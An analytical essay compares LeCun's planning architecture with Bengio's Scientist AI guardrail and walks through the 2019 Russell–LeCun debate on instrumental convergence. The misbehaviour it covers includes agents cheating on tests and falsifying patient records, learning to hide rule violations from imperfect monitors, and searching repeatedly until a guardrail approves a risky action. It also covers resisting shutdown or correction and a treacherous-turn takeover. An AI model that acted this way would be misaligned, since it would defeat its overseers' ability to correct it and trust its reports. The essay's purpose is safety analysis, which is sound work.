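Agrawal and colleagues ran the gradient planner's plans in a simulator and trained the world model on the results. With replanning, this raised success in the maze from 68% to 88%, but it made no difference on Wall or on the block-pushing task Push-T. The method also requires a simulator, since a real robot would have to make the planner's mistakes to learn from them.

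Agrawal and colleagues had more success with adversarial training. They took recorded movements, altered the states and actions slightly in whatever way most increased the prediction error, and trained the model to still predict the original outcome. Performance improved on all six simulated tasks, reaching 98% in the maze, 96% on Wall and 92% on Push-T. They conclude that more data alone would not have been enough, because the predicted cost also has to change smoothly as the actions change.

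*Skill-JEPA* (2026) restricts the planner to action sequences that resemble those in its training data. Liu and colleagues train a network on recorded movements to propose plans, use the world model to choose among them, and allow only a few steps of improvement. In the maze, this raised the success rate from 67.6% to 89.1% with about one twenty-sixth of the computation. In a test on one of the models, the success rate was 84.0% with no improvement steps, 94.7% with two, and 90.7% with twenty.

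These results favor a short search among familiar actions. But LeCun prefers objectives to fixed behaviors partly because a planner can find solutions its designers never thought of, and restricting it to familiar actions makes it less able to do so.

### The reflex policy

Planning is slow, and LeCun's system has a single world model that can work on only one complex task at a time. He therefore adds a fast mode, "Mode-1", in which a network called the policy goes straight from the current state to an action. The system first plans in the slow mode, and training then adjusts the policy until its output for each state is close to the action the planner chose. LeCun compares this to compiling a skill. A robot could run several such policies at once while planning something else.

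The policy chooses an action without using the world model or the cost module. The cost module may still score the current state, and the world model may predict the next one, but LeCun's design uses these results for later learning, not to approve the action.

The case for controllability therefore doesn't apply to reflexes. Suppose the robot with the tray learned its reflex when the safety weight was 0.5. Plan A then had a total cost of 2.5 and plan B had 4, so the robot learned to go through the group. If the designers raise the weight to 5, the planner switches to plan B immediately, but the reflex stays the same until somebody retrains it. The reflex policy also copies any mistakes the planner made, and it produces no predicted future for a person to examine.

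Engineers could have the world model check each reflex before the robot acts, which would take far less time than a full search. LeCun also suggests having the policy draft a plan for the planner to improve, in which case the current costs would apply again.

Liu and colleagues' results roughly show how much such a check helps, although their network learned from recordings instead of from a planner. In the maze, carrying out a single unchecked proposal succeeded 44.7% of the time. Using the world model to choose among many proposals raised this to 78.7%. Single proposals always worked on the cube task and in a simpler building with four rooms, so reflexes may be good enough for routine tasks.

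### Searching for an action the Predictor approves

The scaffold around Bengio's Predictor might search for actions, even though the Predictor itself does not. Suppose a guardrail blocks actions with an estimated risk above 1%. An AI agent proposes actions that all carry a true risk of 10%, and the Predictor mistakenly rates one in 1,000 of them as safe enough to pass. If the scaffold keeps requesting alternatives until one passes, there is a 95% chance that one will pass within 3,000 attempts. Even if the Predictor is honest, the approved action would be ten times as risky as the limit allows.

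An exact posterior would largely avoid this. In the earlier case where true costs vary as much as the errors, a plan that looks two points better than average is really about one point better. Bayes' rule makes this correction automatically, so if the prior was accurate, the plan with the lowest posterior risk would not turn out systematically worse than expected. LeCun's energies do not include this correction.

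A trained network only approximates the posterior, and a long search will tend to find inputs where the approximation is too optimistic. Bengio and colleagues' proof about unjustified confidence covers only the questions people actually ask, but a scaffold that tries thousands of variations submits many unusual questions and selects the most favorable answer.

Designers can reduce the danger by limiting the number of attempts and hiding the Predictor's estimates from the agent. Liu and colleagues' maze experiment partly supports this, because their world model was much more accurate at evaluating plans that hadn't been optimized against it. A scaffold could also stop after a series of rejections and ask a person, because an action that passes on the 3,000th attempt deserves less trust than one that passes on the first.

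## Bengio's way of keeping goals out of the Predictor

Limiting a scaffold's search reduces the risk that a chance error gets a dangerous action approved, but it would not help against a Predictor that had goals of its own and adjusted its estimates to serve them. Bengio's safety argument is mainly about how to train a Predictor so that it is very unlikely to have such goals.

### Predicting an agent without being one

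Suppose a bank asks the Predictor how likely it is that a payment is part of a fraud. The Predictor has to work out what a fraudster would want and which lies would help him. Bengio and colleagues argue that this is still just prediction, because the answer depends only on the prior, the data and the question. An estimate of 40% therefore stays at 40% whether the bank blocks payments above 5% or ignores the estimate. A system with the goal of making the fraud succeed would tell a bank with the 5% limit something like 4%, so that the payment went through.

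In February 2026 LeCun responded to a talk Bengio had given in Delhi. In his post, quoted in *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom*, he began his argument with "I don't think any system can do anything useful without an objective." The Predictor has an objective in the sense that training minimizes a loss, but that loss is meant to measure only how far the Predictor's estimates are from the posterior. For example, a more accurate estimate of the chance of rain lowers the loss whether or not it rains.

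### Consequence-invariant training

A loss that rewards accuracy can still create a preference about the world if the Predictor's answers affect the outcomes it predicts. Suppose the Predictor publishes the chance that a bank will fail. If it publishes 30%, depositors stay calm and the bank fails 30% of the time. If it publishes 95%, they panic and the bank fails 95% of the time. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but the average −log *p* loss is 0.61 for the calm forecast and 0.20 for the alarming one, because the panic makes the outcome easier to predict. Training on the results of published forecasts would therefore favor the forecast that causes the panic.

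Consequence-invariant training is designed to remove this pressure. The dataset stays fixed throughout a training run, so the results of the Predictor's own answers never enter it. Training must not reward or penalize the Predictor for the effects of its answers, whether real or predicted.

Bengio and colleagues also require the developers to choose among saved versions of the Predictor only by measures calculated from the fixed data, not by how well the versions did after deployment. If the developers released ten versions in ten cities and kept the one whose forecasts came true most often, they would probably end up with one that causes panics, even though they had not rewarded any version during training.

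These rules apply to a single training run. If a company repeatedly redesigned its Predictor to suit its customers, the effects of the Predictor's answers could still shape later versions through the designers' choices.

The Predictor still learns to forecast the effects of releasing its answers. But its loss depends only on how accurate those forecasts are, so training does not favor answers whose release would have better effects.

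Bengio and colleagues also define consequence invariance mathematically. They imagine swapping possible futures that have the same prior probability, while leaving the past unchanged. A Predictor is consequence-invariant if its answers stay the same after every such swap. A training process is consequence-invariant if it treats any Predictor and its swapped counterpart alike.

The paper's example is a number that starts at 0 and moves up or down by one at each step. A forecast of "up" makes an upward step more likely. A Predictor with the goal of bringing the number to 5 would forecast "up" below 5 and "down" above it. Swapping up and down would turn this into steering toward −5, so a consequence-invariant Predictor can't do it. It could still steer toward 0, because the swap leaves 0 unchanged. The protection therefore depends on how many such swaps exist, which the paper doesn't analyze.

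Bengio and colleagues prove that the exact posterior has this property. A partly trained Predictor almost certainly won't, because its errors will favor some futures over others. The researchers therefore require the property only of the training process, and they acknowledge that it is hard to verify from a system's behavior.

### The guardrail threshold

The guardrail in the paper compares two risks: the probability of harm if the scaffold releases an answer, and the probability if it abstains. It measures both in log-odds:

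logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

The scaffold withholds the answer if

logit P(harm if released) − logit P(harm if withheld) ≥ *α*

where *α* is a threshold set by the designers. Suppose the risk is 0.1% if the scaffold abstains and 0.3% if it answers. The difference in log-odds is about 1.1, so the scaffold withholds the answer if *α* is 0.5 and releases it if *α* is 1.5. In an agent, the same check would apply to a proposed action, and abstaining would mean falling back on a safe default.

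This comparison excludes harm that would happen anyway. A hurricane may be likely to kill people whether or not the Predictor answers a question about it, so a fixed 1% limit on the risk of deaths could block even a helpful answer.

But a threshold on the change in log-odds can block a tiny increase in risk and allow a much larger one. An answer that raises a risk from one in a million to three in a million also scores 1.1, so a threshold of 0.5 would block it. The same threshold would allow an answer that raises a risk from 50% to 60%, which scores only 0.4. Designers would probably want to limit the absolute increase as well.

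Small increases in risk can also add up. If each of ten answers adds 0.4 to the log-odds of the same harm, each stays below a threshold of 0.5, but together they raise a risk of 0.1% to about 5%. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a separate limit, *A*_safe, for the whole period of use. They suggest giving the system a risk budget to divide among its answers, but leave the details to future work.

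The rule also assumes that abstaining is safe. If a car sends a query about whether to brake for a child and gets no answer, the lack of an answer could cause harm. Bengio and colleagues say such cases need a separate analysis.

Someone also has to define harm, which is much the same problem as writing LeCun's intrinsic cost. Bengio and colleagues concede that a definition able to withstand optimization pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. But their approach lets designers describe harm in ordinary language, and the Predictor can take several readings of that description into account. If there is a 40% chance that "harm" covers publishing someone's address, the guardrail can factor in that reading. The definition is also not part of the Predictor's objective, so a bad one does not give the Predictor a bad goal, though it does make the guardrail miss some harms.

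### A veto and a weighted cost

LeCun's cost module combines all its terms into a single number, which Meta AI describes as the agent's level of discomfort. In the 2019 debate with Stuart Russell and others, reproduced by the French site Parlons Futur, LeCun wrote that only someone "unbelievably stupid" would give a superintelligent machine open-ended objectives without "safeguard terms in the objective". Such a safeguard is weighed against the other terms, while Bengio's guardrail can block an action regardless of its benefits.

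*AI Safety* gives the example of an AI agent that plans to install a software patch. The Predictor would estimate how likely the patch is to fix the flaw, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness. Suppose that the agent can install a quick patch or a carefully tested one, and that LeCun's safety cost equals the excess log-odds of harm.

| | Task cost | Excess log-odds of harm | Total cost with safety weight 2 | Total cost with safety weight 5 | Veto at 0.5 |
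|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick patch | 1 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 6.5 | Blocks it |
| Tested patch | 4 | 0.2 | 4.4 | 5.0 | Allows it |

LeCun's planner would choose the quick patch with a safety weight of 2 and the tested patch with a weight of 5. If a deadline raises the tested patch's task cost from 4 to 8, its total at a weight of 5 becomes 9, and the planner switches back to the quick patch. The veto still blocks the quick patch, because the deadline has not made that patch any safer.

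The cost term has advantages too. It favors the safer of two acceptable plans, whereas the veto treats an excess of 0.49 the same as an excess of zero. In colloquium slides, LeCun (2022) specifies that all the cost terms are differentiable, so a planner can calculate which small changes would make a plan safer, while a veto only rejects the plan. Designers could use both, with a cost to guide the search and a veto to check the result.

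LeCun's February 2026 post describes guardrails as constraints that a system must satisfy by construction. If AMI Labs built them that way, its planner would reject the quick patch too. The remaining difference would be that LeCun's planner uses the same world model to search for plans and to check their safety, while Bengio's Predictor would evaluate plans made by another system, and its training would not depend on whether those plans succeeded.

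Both men are trying to move goals out of learned weights, where nobody can easily read them, and into explicit parts of the system. LeCun puts them in the cost module, and Bengio puts them in the scaffold. In both designs, though, a trained network still has to interpret the goals. For example, applying an explicit rule against harming people requires a network to recognize when an action would harm them, and that network is much harder to read than the rule.

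### The safety bound

Consequence-invariant training removes one reason a Predictor might become dangerous. A dangerous Predictor could still arise by accident, and Bengio and colleagues try to limit the probability of this.

They call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than *A*_safe, compared with always abstaining. The definition concerns effects rather than motives. It covers a Predictor with a hidden goal and also one whose mistakes happen to fit together in the same harmful way. Their theorem is:

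P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ *C*_bad × *R*_shell

*R*_shell measures how common dangerous Predictors are before training. Sorting every possible starting network into narrow bands by loss groups together networks that are about equally far from the posterior. *R*_shell is the largest share of dangerous networks in any band. *C*_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make the dangerous share of any band.

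If *R*_shell is one in a billion and *C*_bad is 1,000, the probability of a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million. If *C*_bad is 100 million, the limit rises to 10%. If *C*_bad is a billion, the limit is 100%, so the theorem rules nothing out.

Before training, at most a share *R*_shell of any band is dangerous, and training multiplies that share by at most *C*_bad. The dangerous share after training is therefore at most *R*_shell × *C*_bad in every band, and so also among the trained Predictors as a whole, whichever bands they end up in. Showing that the two numbers are small is the hard part.

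*R*_shell might be small for harms that require many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that gradually damages the mental health of 100 users. The guardrail would have to wrongly approve 100 critical replies to each user, which makes 10,000 errors. If 1% of the Predictors in a band made any particular error, and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be 10^−20,000.

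But a neural network's errors are often related. Suppose one Predictor in 1,000 has failed to learn that constant agreement can deepen a delusion. That gap could cause all 10,000 errors, so *R*_shell would be at least one in 1,000 however many users were involved. With a *C*_bad of 1,000, the limit would already be 100%. Bengio and colleagues say that their theorem does not assume that errors are independent, and they warn that dangerous Predictors could be much more common if the loss barely penalizes the harmful errors. This seems to me the weakest point in the argument, because neural networks are good at generalizing from one case to many similar ones.

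*C*_bad might be small because consequence-invariant training contains no signal that points toward dangerous Predictors. Training could still favor them by accident if they had something in common with accurate ones. For example, a network that is good at predicting schemers might have developed some of the mechanisms needed for scheming.

In an appendix, Bengio and colleagues allow that *C*_bad may grow exponentially with the number of coordinated errors a harm requires. If *C*_bad equaled *e* raised to that number, it would reach about 66 million at 18 errors. They expect *R*_shell to shrink much faster than *C*_bad grows, because a Predictor answers vastly more questions than any one harm depends on.

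Nobody can calculate either number directly. Researchers could search for dangerous Predictors among those with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that *R*_shell is small, though finding none would not confirm it. Researchers could also test whether information available during training, such as the gradients, helps identify the dangerous Predictors in a band. If it does, *C*_bad might be large.

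### What is proved and what is left out

The table separates the mathematical results from the premises that the safety case also needs.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| *C*_bad × *R*_shell limits the probability of a dangerous Predictor, if training meets the definition of *C*_bad | Proved |
| The exact posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved |
| *R*_shell is tiny for realistic harms | Supported by an informal argument |
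| *C*_bad is small enough | Assumed, with consequence-invariant training as the main reason |
| The exact posterior would be safe behind the guardrail | Assumed |
| The prior and the dataset do not favor harmful outcomes | Assumed |

Bengio and colleagues offer a simpler result for readers who doubt the assumption about *C*_bad. If the Predictor converges to the posterior, and the posterior is safe with the guardrail in place, then the system becomes safe in the limit. But no real Predictor will reach that limit, and the larger theorem is meant to cover the period before it.

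The definition of danger also relies on the posterior's estimate of harm, which may differ from the true risk. If the dataset contains no sign that a new chemical is toxic, a Predictor could approve its release without counting as dangerous.

The paper excludes several other risks:

- **Misuse:** a person uses honest answers to do harm.
- **Honest error:** the Predictor makes isolated mistakes because it lacks data or computing power.
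- **Unsafe scaffolds:** someone builds a harmful agent around the Predictor.
- **Attacks:** someone crafts deceptive queries, or selects the training data to produce a harmful posterior.
- **Interaction:** several Predictors that are safe separately cause harm together.

LawZero acknowledges most of these limits in its press release, which describes the paper as a formal case resting on assumptions. The theorem excludes many of the ways people already cause harm with AI. It is therefore useful mainly as an argument about hidden goals, and a safe product would need other protections.

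### Objections to non-agency

Suppose a classifier rates how good each chess move is, and a few lines of code play the move it rates highest. The classifier has become a chess player, though its weights are unchanged. A critic could conclude that "non-agentic" mostly describes how people use a system rather than the system itself.

The reply is that the combination is an agent, but the classifier still behaves differently from one. If the code were changed to play the lowest-rated move, an honest classifier would give the same ratings and lose, while a system trying to win that knew about the change would give its best move the lowest rating. This difference matters when people want to stop a plan, because an honest Predictor will not change its answers to get around them. But its honesty offers no protection if people use the ratings to pursue a bad goal.

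**Predictions that alter what they predict.** Consequence-invariant training stops the Predictor from learning to cause a bank panic, but the scaffold still has to publish some number. Bengio and colleagues want it to choose a forecast *q* that remains correct after its release:

*q* = *Q*(bank fails | scaffold publishes *q*)

In the bank example, both 30% and 95% satisfy this equation. The scaffold can choose between them by an explicit rule, such as preferring the forecast that leads to less harm. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing the forecast that is least definite about the future, regardless of its consequences. Both rules give 30%. The choice still affects the world, but people can read the rule used to make it.

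Sometimes no forecast is consistent. Suppose any forecast above 50% prompts a government rescue that cuts the risk of failure to 10%, while the risk without a rescue is 80%. The most accurate forecast the scaffold can publish is 50%, which is still 30 points too low. It might do better to publish nothing or to explain both possibilities. The method also depends on the Predictor correctly judging the effects of answers it may never give, which Fornasiere and colleagues call an open problem.

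The Predictor might represent a danger internally but leave it out of its answers. The Explainer's written reasons help, because a false explanation should conflict with other probabilities and raise the loss. But they can't reveal knowledge that can't be put into words.

Bengio and colleagues argue that the safety bound does not require a full solution. They count hidden knowledge as dangerous only if it leads to harmful errors in the guardrail's estimates, and *R*_shell already counts any Predictor that makes such errors. The argument is logically sound, but it makes the bound depend even more on *R*_shell, which nobody can measure.

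Training might also produce a goal-seeking process inside the network, even though the loss never rewards one. A perfectly trained Predictor would be safe from such a process, because the posterior would fully determine its answers. Until training reached that point, the process could answer honestly almost all the time and lie only when it mattered. If it lied on one training question in a million, and each lie added an average of 5 units of loss, the average loss over all questions would rise by only 0.000005.

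Bengio and colleagues partly address this by requiring that questions about harm make up a substantial share of the training. They also give the Predictor no memory between questions, which makes a long plan harder to carry out. But copies of the same network could follow the same strategy without communicating, and the scaffold may supply a history of earlier questions. These measures make a hidden goal-seeker less likely to succeed, and the bound has to cover the remaining risk.

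Anyone could misuse the Predictor, for instance by adding a scaffold that makes it a harmful agent, so Fornasiere and colleagues accept that access would need to be restricted and regulated. For a public service, they suggest allowing only factual questions and refusing questions about how agents behave, such as what an expert chemist would do to make a drug. Another copy of the system would screen out questions likely to lead to serious harm.

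These restrictions would also block many harmless questions, such as how a competitor will respond to a price cut. And they work only while the operator controls access to the Predictor, so they would fail if its weights were published.

### Competing with agents

A system can be useful without preferring any outcome, as weather forecasting models are. LeCun's objection is stronger for work that consists of actions, such as repairing software or running a warehouse, because someone or something has to choose the next step.

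Bengio and colleagues would let the scaffold search the web, query databases and run programs when this makes the answer to the current question more accurate. New documents would have to go through contextualization first, and a trained component that chose tools would have to be judged by accuracy instead of by its effects on the world. Bengio and colleagues do not let the Predictor learn from feedback on its own actions, because that would bring back the pressure that consequence-invariant training removes. An agent trained on such feedback might therefore become better at practical work than the Predictor with the same resources.

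As a guardrail, the Predictor would have to understand the agent's job well enough to detect, for example, a weakness hidden in a long piece of code, though it would not have to do the job itself. It would also have to avoid false alarms. If an agent takes 200 safe actions to finish a task and the guardrail wrongly blocks 1% of them, the agent has only a 13% chance of finishing without interruption. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the chance is 82%.

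LawZero says there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety" in its design, referring to the Predictor, whose training is meant to make it both more accurate and more honest. Checking every action would still add delay and expense, which a company in a hurry could avoid by raising the threshold or switching the guardrail off.

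## Disagreements about risk that precede the designs

A guardrail that slows work down is worth having only if the danger is serious enough. Bengio and LeCun discussed the danger in public in 2019, when their views on it were much closer than they are now. That was three years before LeCun published his architecture and six years before Bengio and his colleagues proposed Scientist AI.

### Whether most goals favor survival and control

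In their September 2019 *Scientific American* essay *Don't Fear the Terminator*, LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argue that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. Intelligence and that drive went together in human evolution because intelligence helped our often violent ancestors gain status and have children. They contrast this with orangutans, which are highly intelligent but live mostly alone, and whose females do not seek dominance. AI systems did not go through natural selection, so they have no survival instinct unless somebody gives them one.

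LeCun shared the essay on Facebook, and the forum post *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the argument that followed. Stuart Russell objected that a machine needs no survival instinct to resist being switched off. Any goal is enough, he argued, because a robot "can't fetch the coffee if it's dead."

Russell described a mathematical model in which a robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A human may switch the robot off before it gets the coffee, but the robot has a button that switches off the human. If the coffee is worth 1 and there is a 1% chance that the human will intervene, the robot's expected reward is 0.99 if it leaves the human alone and 1 if it presses the button. Its best plan is therefore to press the button, even though nobody gave it any hatred or ambition.

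Instrumental convergence is the general claim that agents with very different goals have reason to pursue some of the same intermediate ones. In his September 2026 blog post, Bengio lists staying in operation, learning about the world and gaining control over it as examples. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* adds that, to be more certain of survival, a machine might first end its dependence on people and then make sure they could never switch it off.

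LeCun gave Russell five answers:

- Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no more reason to stay on.
- Only very foolish designers would leave out safeguard terms.
- People could add new terms if the robot misbehaved in a way they had not foreseen.
- Even a very intelligent machine is physically vulnerable, just as a virus can kill a person.
- A second machine built only to stop the first would win, given similar computing power, because specialized machines beat general ones.

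He compared leaving out the safeguards to building cars without brakes.

The answer about delivered coffee works for short tasks, but the incentive to resist shutdown grows with the length of the task. Suppose the robot has to make coffee every day for 1,000 days, and each day there is a 0.1% chance that somebody switches it off for good. It will work for about 632 days on average, so preventing the shutdown would add about 368 days of coffee.

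Safeguard terms also work in Russell's model, where any penalty above 0.01 for harming the human makes it better for the robot to leave the button alone. However, the robot could get the same benefit as pressing the button by disabling its own off switch, which hurts nobody. Zador similarly suggested that an all-powerful robot could put a force field around the switch instead of killing people. Russell replied that researchers were trying to avoid this too.

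Zador made a better point when he noted that attacking people is risky for a robot that is not all-powerful, because they may retaliate. If an attack had a 2% chance of failing and leading people to shut the robot down, the robot's expected reward would be 0.98, and it would do better to leave the human alone. Russell's argument therefore establishes an incentive that risks such as retaliation can outweigh. Bengio and his colleagues accept this in their 2025 paper, but they expect those risks to shrink as machines become more capable. They argue that a deal between people and a self-preserving machine would probably last only until the machine could win a conflict.

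LeCun's most important answer is that people can correct the objective. But turning the coffee robot into a tea robot would end its coffee deliveries as surely as switching it off would, so its current objective gives it a reason to prevent the change. Correction works only if the robot cannot resist it, or if the original objective already makes the robot accept correction.

By the end of the exchange, LeCun had narrowed the disagreement roughly to the risk of accidentally building a powerful system with a bad objective that nobody could modify. He suggested that everyone might agree that nobody can predict all the effects of a fixed objective, and that people must therefore be able to update it.

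LeCun mentioned that Facebook, his employer, no longer maximized clicks. Russell answered that the company must therefore have given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people, which he thought showed how easily competent people choose a bad one. LeCun called the case unremarkable because Facebook had noticed the side effects and acted on them. The example supports both of them. The designers did make the mistake, but they could correct it because the software had no means of stopping them.

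### What recent experiments add

LeCun also told Russell that "simple terms in the objective" could easily prevent the behavior he feared. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), an experiment on AI programming agents, provides some support for this. Researchers gave seven models tasks in which a test contradicted the specification. Five of the models cheated to satisfy the test, in 88% of the matching episodes. After the researchers added one sentence stating which requirement took priority, none of the models cheated in 280 further episodes, and in 279 the agent left the test failing and reported the conflict.

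The other two models, both versions of Anthropic's Claude, had followed the specification even without the extra sentence. So giving an agent a measurable target doesn't inevitably make it cheat. But the extra sentence worked because the researchers already knew about the conflict.

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes what can happen when an agent's instructions do not point out that its goal conflicts with the rules. In one scenario, when the instructions required Qwen3.6-27B to reach a patient satisfaction target, it honestly reported that the result was too low. When they only offered an incentive to reach it, the model rewrote the patient records, raising scores of 80 to 84 into the low 90s. The researchers suggest that a direct order often makes the conflict obvious enough that the agent refuses.

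These results support Russell's claim that a harmless-looking goal can produce behavior nobody asked for. They are weaker evidence for instrumental convergence, because falsifying a score is a shortcut to one goal, while staying in operation would help with almost any goal.

Arepo (2026), in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, argues that the idea has never been clearly defined, and that even his best interpretation of it predicts AI behavior poorly. The first objection does not apply to Russell's model, which is exact. But the model assumes that the robot has one fixed goal and always finds the best plan. The coffee example doesn't show how closely a trained system fits this description, which is an empirical question.

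### Timing

In 2019 Bengio accepted most of Russell's argument. He wrote that we might build machines that could defeat our attempts to give them safe objectives, "although probably not in the near future." He also agreed with LeCun that the real problem was quite different from the Terminator stories in the media. His later alarm therefore seems to come more from a change of mind about timing than from a new argument about goals. In September 2026 he told AFP that humanity was "losing control" of AI, according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026).

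LeCun thought in 2019 that the discussion was premature. He wrote that until someone had "a hint of a beginning of a design" for an intelligent autonomous system, they were arguing about the sex of angels. He also said in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Yann LeCun* episode that such questions were not worth asking yet because the technology did not exist.

By that standard, the discussion stopped being premature in 2022, when LeCun published a design for autonomous intelligent agents. He had asked only for the beginning of a design, so his met the standard even if it was still a long way from a working machine. Researchers have since used parts of it to control real robots.

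His expectations about language models have held up less well. In slides from January 2024, LeCun (2024) wrote that the models cannot plan their answers. ThePrint reported that after he left Meta, he still maintained that they "cannot develop, intuition or any real human intelligence skills". In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), he says he has no doubt that machines will eventually match people in every domain, but that current systems do not come close to animals and humans in planning or in understanding the physical world.

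| LeCun's expectation | Progress by November 2026 |
|---|---|
| 2019: no good design exists for a machine that finds new strategies for an objective in the real world | Agents do this on computers, but much less reliably with physical objects |
| January 2024: language models cannot plan, and fixing their errors requires a major redesign | Models wrote a proof of VP ≠ VNP, and the best scored 70.3% on the standard version of ARC-AGI-3 |
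| Early 2026: AI is not close to animals or humans in understanding the physical world | The best model completed 61 of 100 simulated robot episodes, but no model finished loading the washing machine |
| February 2026: human-level AI will arrive gradually | Still open |

LeCun told a summit audience in New Delhi that people who are young today may live to see AI match human abilities (Deepali, 2026, *LeCun at AI India Impact Summit*). His case is strongest on the physical world. On mathematics and problem-solving, developers got far more out of language models than he expected, so his longer timelines deserve less confidence than they did in 2024. But the same evidence doesn't confirm Bengio's fear, because a machine can become very capable without escaping human control.

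### Gradual progress and the comparison with aviation

LeCun argues that AI will become safe the way other technologies did. He reminded Russell that early jetliners lost wings and early cars had no seat belts. He has also compared worrying about superhuman AI today to worrying about turbojet safety in 1920, when nobody had an engine to study. He thinks getting AI slightly wrong may hurt some people, as cars and airplanes have, but he is confident it will not wipe out humanity.

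Whether engineers can make a technology safe by learning from mistakes depends on how many of those mistakes are recoverable. Suppose they need to learn from 100 serious failures before the technology is mature. If each failure has a 0.01% chance of being irreversible, the chance of at least one irreversible failure is about 1%. If each has a 1% chance, the total rises to about 63%. Aviation could learn from accidents because no airplane crash could destroy the people who would investigate it. Bengio doubts that the same holds for advanced agents, and the history of airplanes can't show whether he is right.

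Bengio also expects gradual progress, but gradual progress does not guarantee enough time to respond. The 2025 paper says there may be no definite moment when machines reach human level, only "a steady increase in risks" as abilities such as hacking and persuasion improve. He had warned LeCun in 2019 that misaligned objectives would become more harmful as the systems pursuing them grew more powerful, leaving little time to react. The leading models' jump on ARC-AGI-3 took only eight months. A company could fix a bad software update in that time, but a regulator would have trouble writing and enforcing a safety standard.

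Gradual growth in ability can also produce a sudden change in behavior. Suppose a machine's objective gives a value of 1 to cooperating, 10 to a successful takeover and 0 to a failed one. Cooperation is the better choice until the chance of success passes 10%. If that chance starts at zero and rises by one percentage point a month, the machine will cooperate for ten months and then attempt a takeover. Bengio and his colleagues call this a treacherous turn, an established term in the field. LeCun would answer that no sane designer would give a takeover a value of 10. But the value could come from instrumental goals, since control might help the machine do more of whatever its designers did ask for.

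Engineers who correct faults as they appear may also make the remaining faults harder to see. In *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, Baum (2026) analyzes an agent that earns a reward for completing its mission and receives a penalty when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Suppose the mission is worth 10 points, the penalty is 20, and breaking the rule raises the chance of success from 50% to 90%. Before any penalty, breaking the rule gains the agent an average of 4 points. If the monitor catches 30% of violations, the expected penalty is 6 points, so the agent does better by obeying. If the agent learns to hide violations so that the monitor catches only 10%, the expected penalty falls to 2 points, and training will favor the hidden violation.

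Unlike an airplane part, an agent trained by reward can learn what its inspectors miss. Baum acknowledges that better monitors help, but argues that more training can make the agent better at evading them. This is a good objection to relying on repeated correction of such agents. It applies less directly to LeCun's planner, whose hard-wired costs do not change with training, though a search for low-cost plans can still find bad plans that those costs fail to penalize.

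### The burden of proof

Bengio and LeCun also disagree about what to do while the size of the risk is unknown. Bengio and his colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, which calls for caution when a harm could be extremely severe and nobody can say how likely it is. They note that scientists have applied it to geoengineering and to experiments that make viruses more dangerous. They also cite surveys in which many machine-learning researchers put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from superhuman AI above 10%. In their view, developers should show that an experiment will not endanger humanity before running it.

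LeCun regards safety as part of making a product work. When a World Economic Forum moderator asked how to get the AI that people want, he began by saying that you try to make it work well and reliably. He expects people who warn of extinction to supply a plausible design for the machine they fear, and he told Russell and Bengio that "existential threats to humanity have to be explicitly designed as such." Russell offered climate change as a counterexample, arguing that nobody designed fossil-fuel companies to threaten humanity, but they pursued profit and resisted attempts to stop them.

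Bengio suggested in 2019 that the two sides might differ mainly in how much risk they would tolerate. He wrote that LeCun and Zador seemed satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not. If failure meant extinction, the remaining 0.1% would amount to eight million expected deaths in a world of eight billion people.

Caution can also cause harm. LeCun says in his conversation with Manyika that automatic emergency braking, which relies on neural networks, has reduced frontal collisions by 40%. Keeping such networks off the road until somebody proved them harmless would have led to more deaths. Suppose a ten-year delay to advanced AI would halve the risk of extinction, but would also forgo medical advances that save a million lives a year, or 10 million in total. If the original risk is 0.1%, halving it saves 4 million lives on average, so the delay is not worth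 it. If the risk is 1%, halving it saves 40 million, so it is worth it.

The calculation counts only people alive today, and Bengio could reasonably add future generations, which would strongly favor delay. Some estimate of the probability is still necessary, because otherwise a severe harm of unknown likelihood could justify blocking almost anything. The same reasoning could even count against Scientist AI, whose safety bound depends on two numbers that nobody can yet measure. Bengio's position is more convincing as a demand for evidence in proportion to the stakes than for proof.

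If LeCun is wrong, engineers may be unable to learn from the failure, so the absence of a catastrophe so far is limited reassurance. His brake comparison also weakens the case for waiting for a finished design. Carmakers did not need a crash to know that a car would have to stop, and the need to control a planning machine could be similarly foreseeable.

**The Munk Debate.** Bengio and LeCun debated the question publicly on June 22, 2023, in the Canadian series Munk Debates. The resolution was "Be it resolved, AI research and development poses an existential threat." Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark spoke in favor, and LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell spoke against. A week earlier, LeCun had called the idea of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous", according to Taylor (2023), in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*.

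The forum post *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* records that 67% of the audience supported the resolution in the opening vote and 33% opposed it. Although 92% had said they were open to changing their minds, Munk Debates (2023) reported that only 3% did. The shift favored LeCun and Mitchell, who won under the organizers' rules, but nearly two-thirds of the audience still agreed with Bengio and Tegmark. The voting system failed at the end and attendees had to vote by email, so a three-point change could easily reflect who replied.

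The resolution did not specify a probability, so two people who both put the risk at 1% could have voted on opposite sides, depending on whether they found 1% alarming. The vote is therefore weak evidence of what the audience expected to happen. Much of the dispute between the speakers was also about how small a risk has to be before people may ignore it.

### Two meanings of control

In his February 2026 post, LeCun takes control to mean that people choose the system's goal and the system can pursue no other. Bengio wants assurance that the system has no goal of its own that could compete with the ones people choose.

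Each meaning calls for a different test. An engineer can test whether a robot is steerable by telling it to fetch tea instead of coffee. A researcher can test whether a Predictor has a goal by changing who would benefit from an answer and checking whether the answer changes. A flattering chatbot passes the first kind of test because it takes on almost any task, but it fails the second if it rates a poem more highly after the user claims to have written it.

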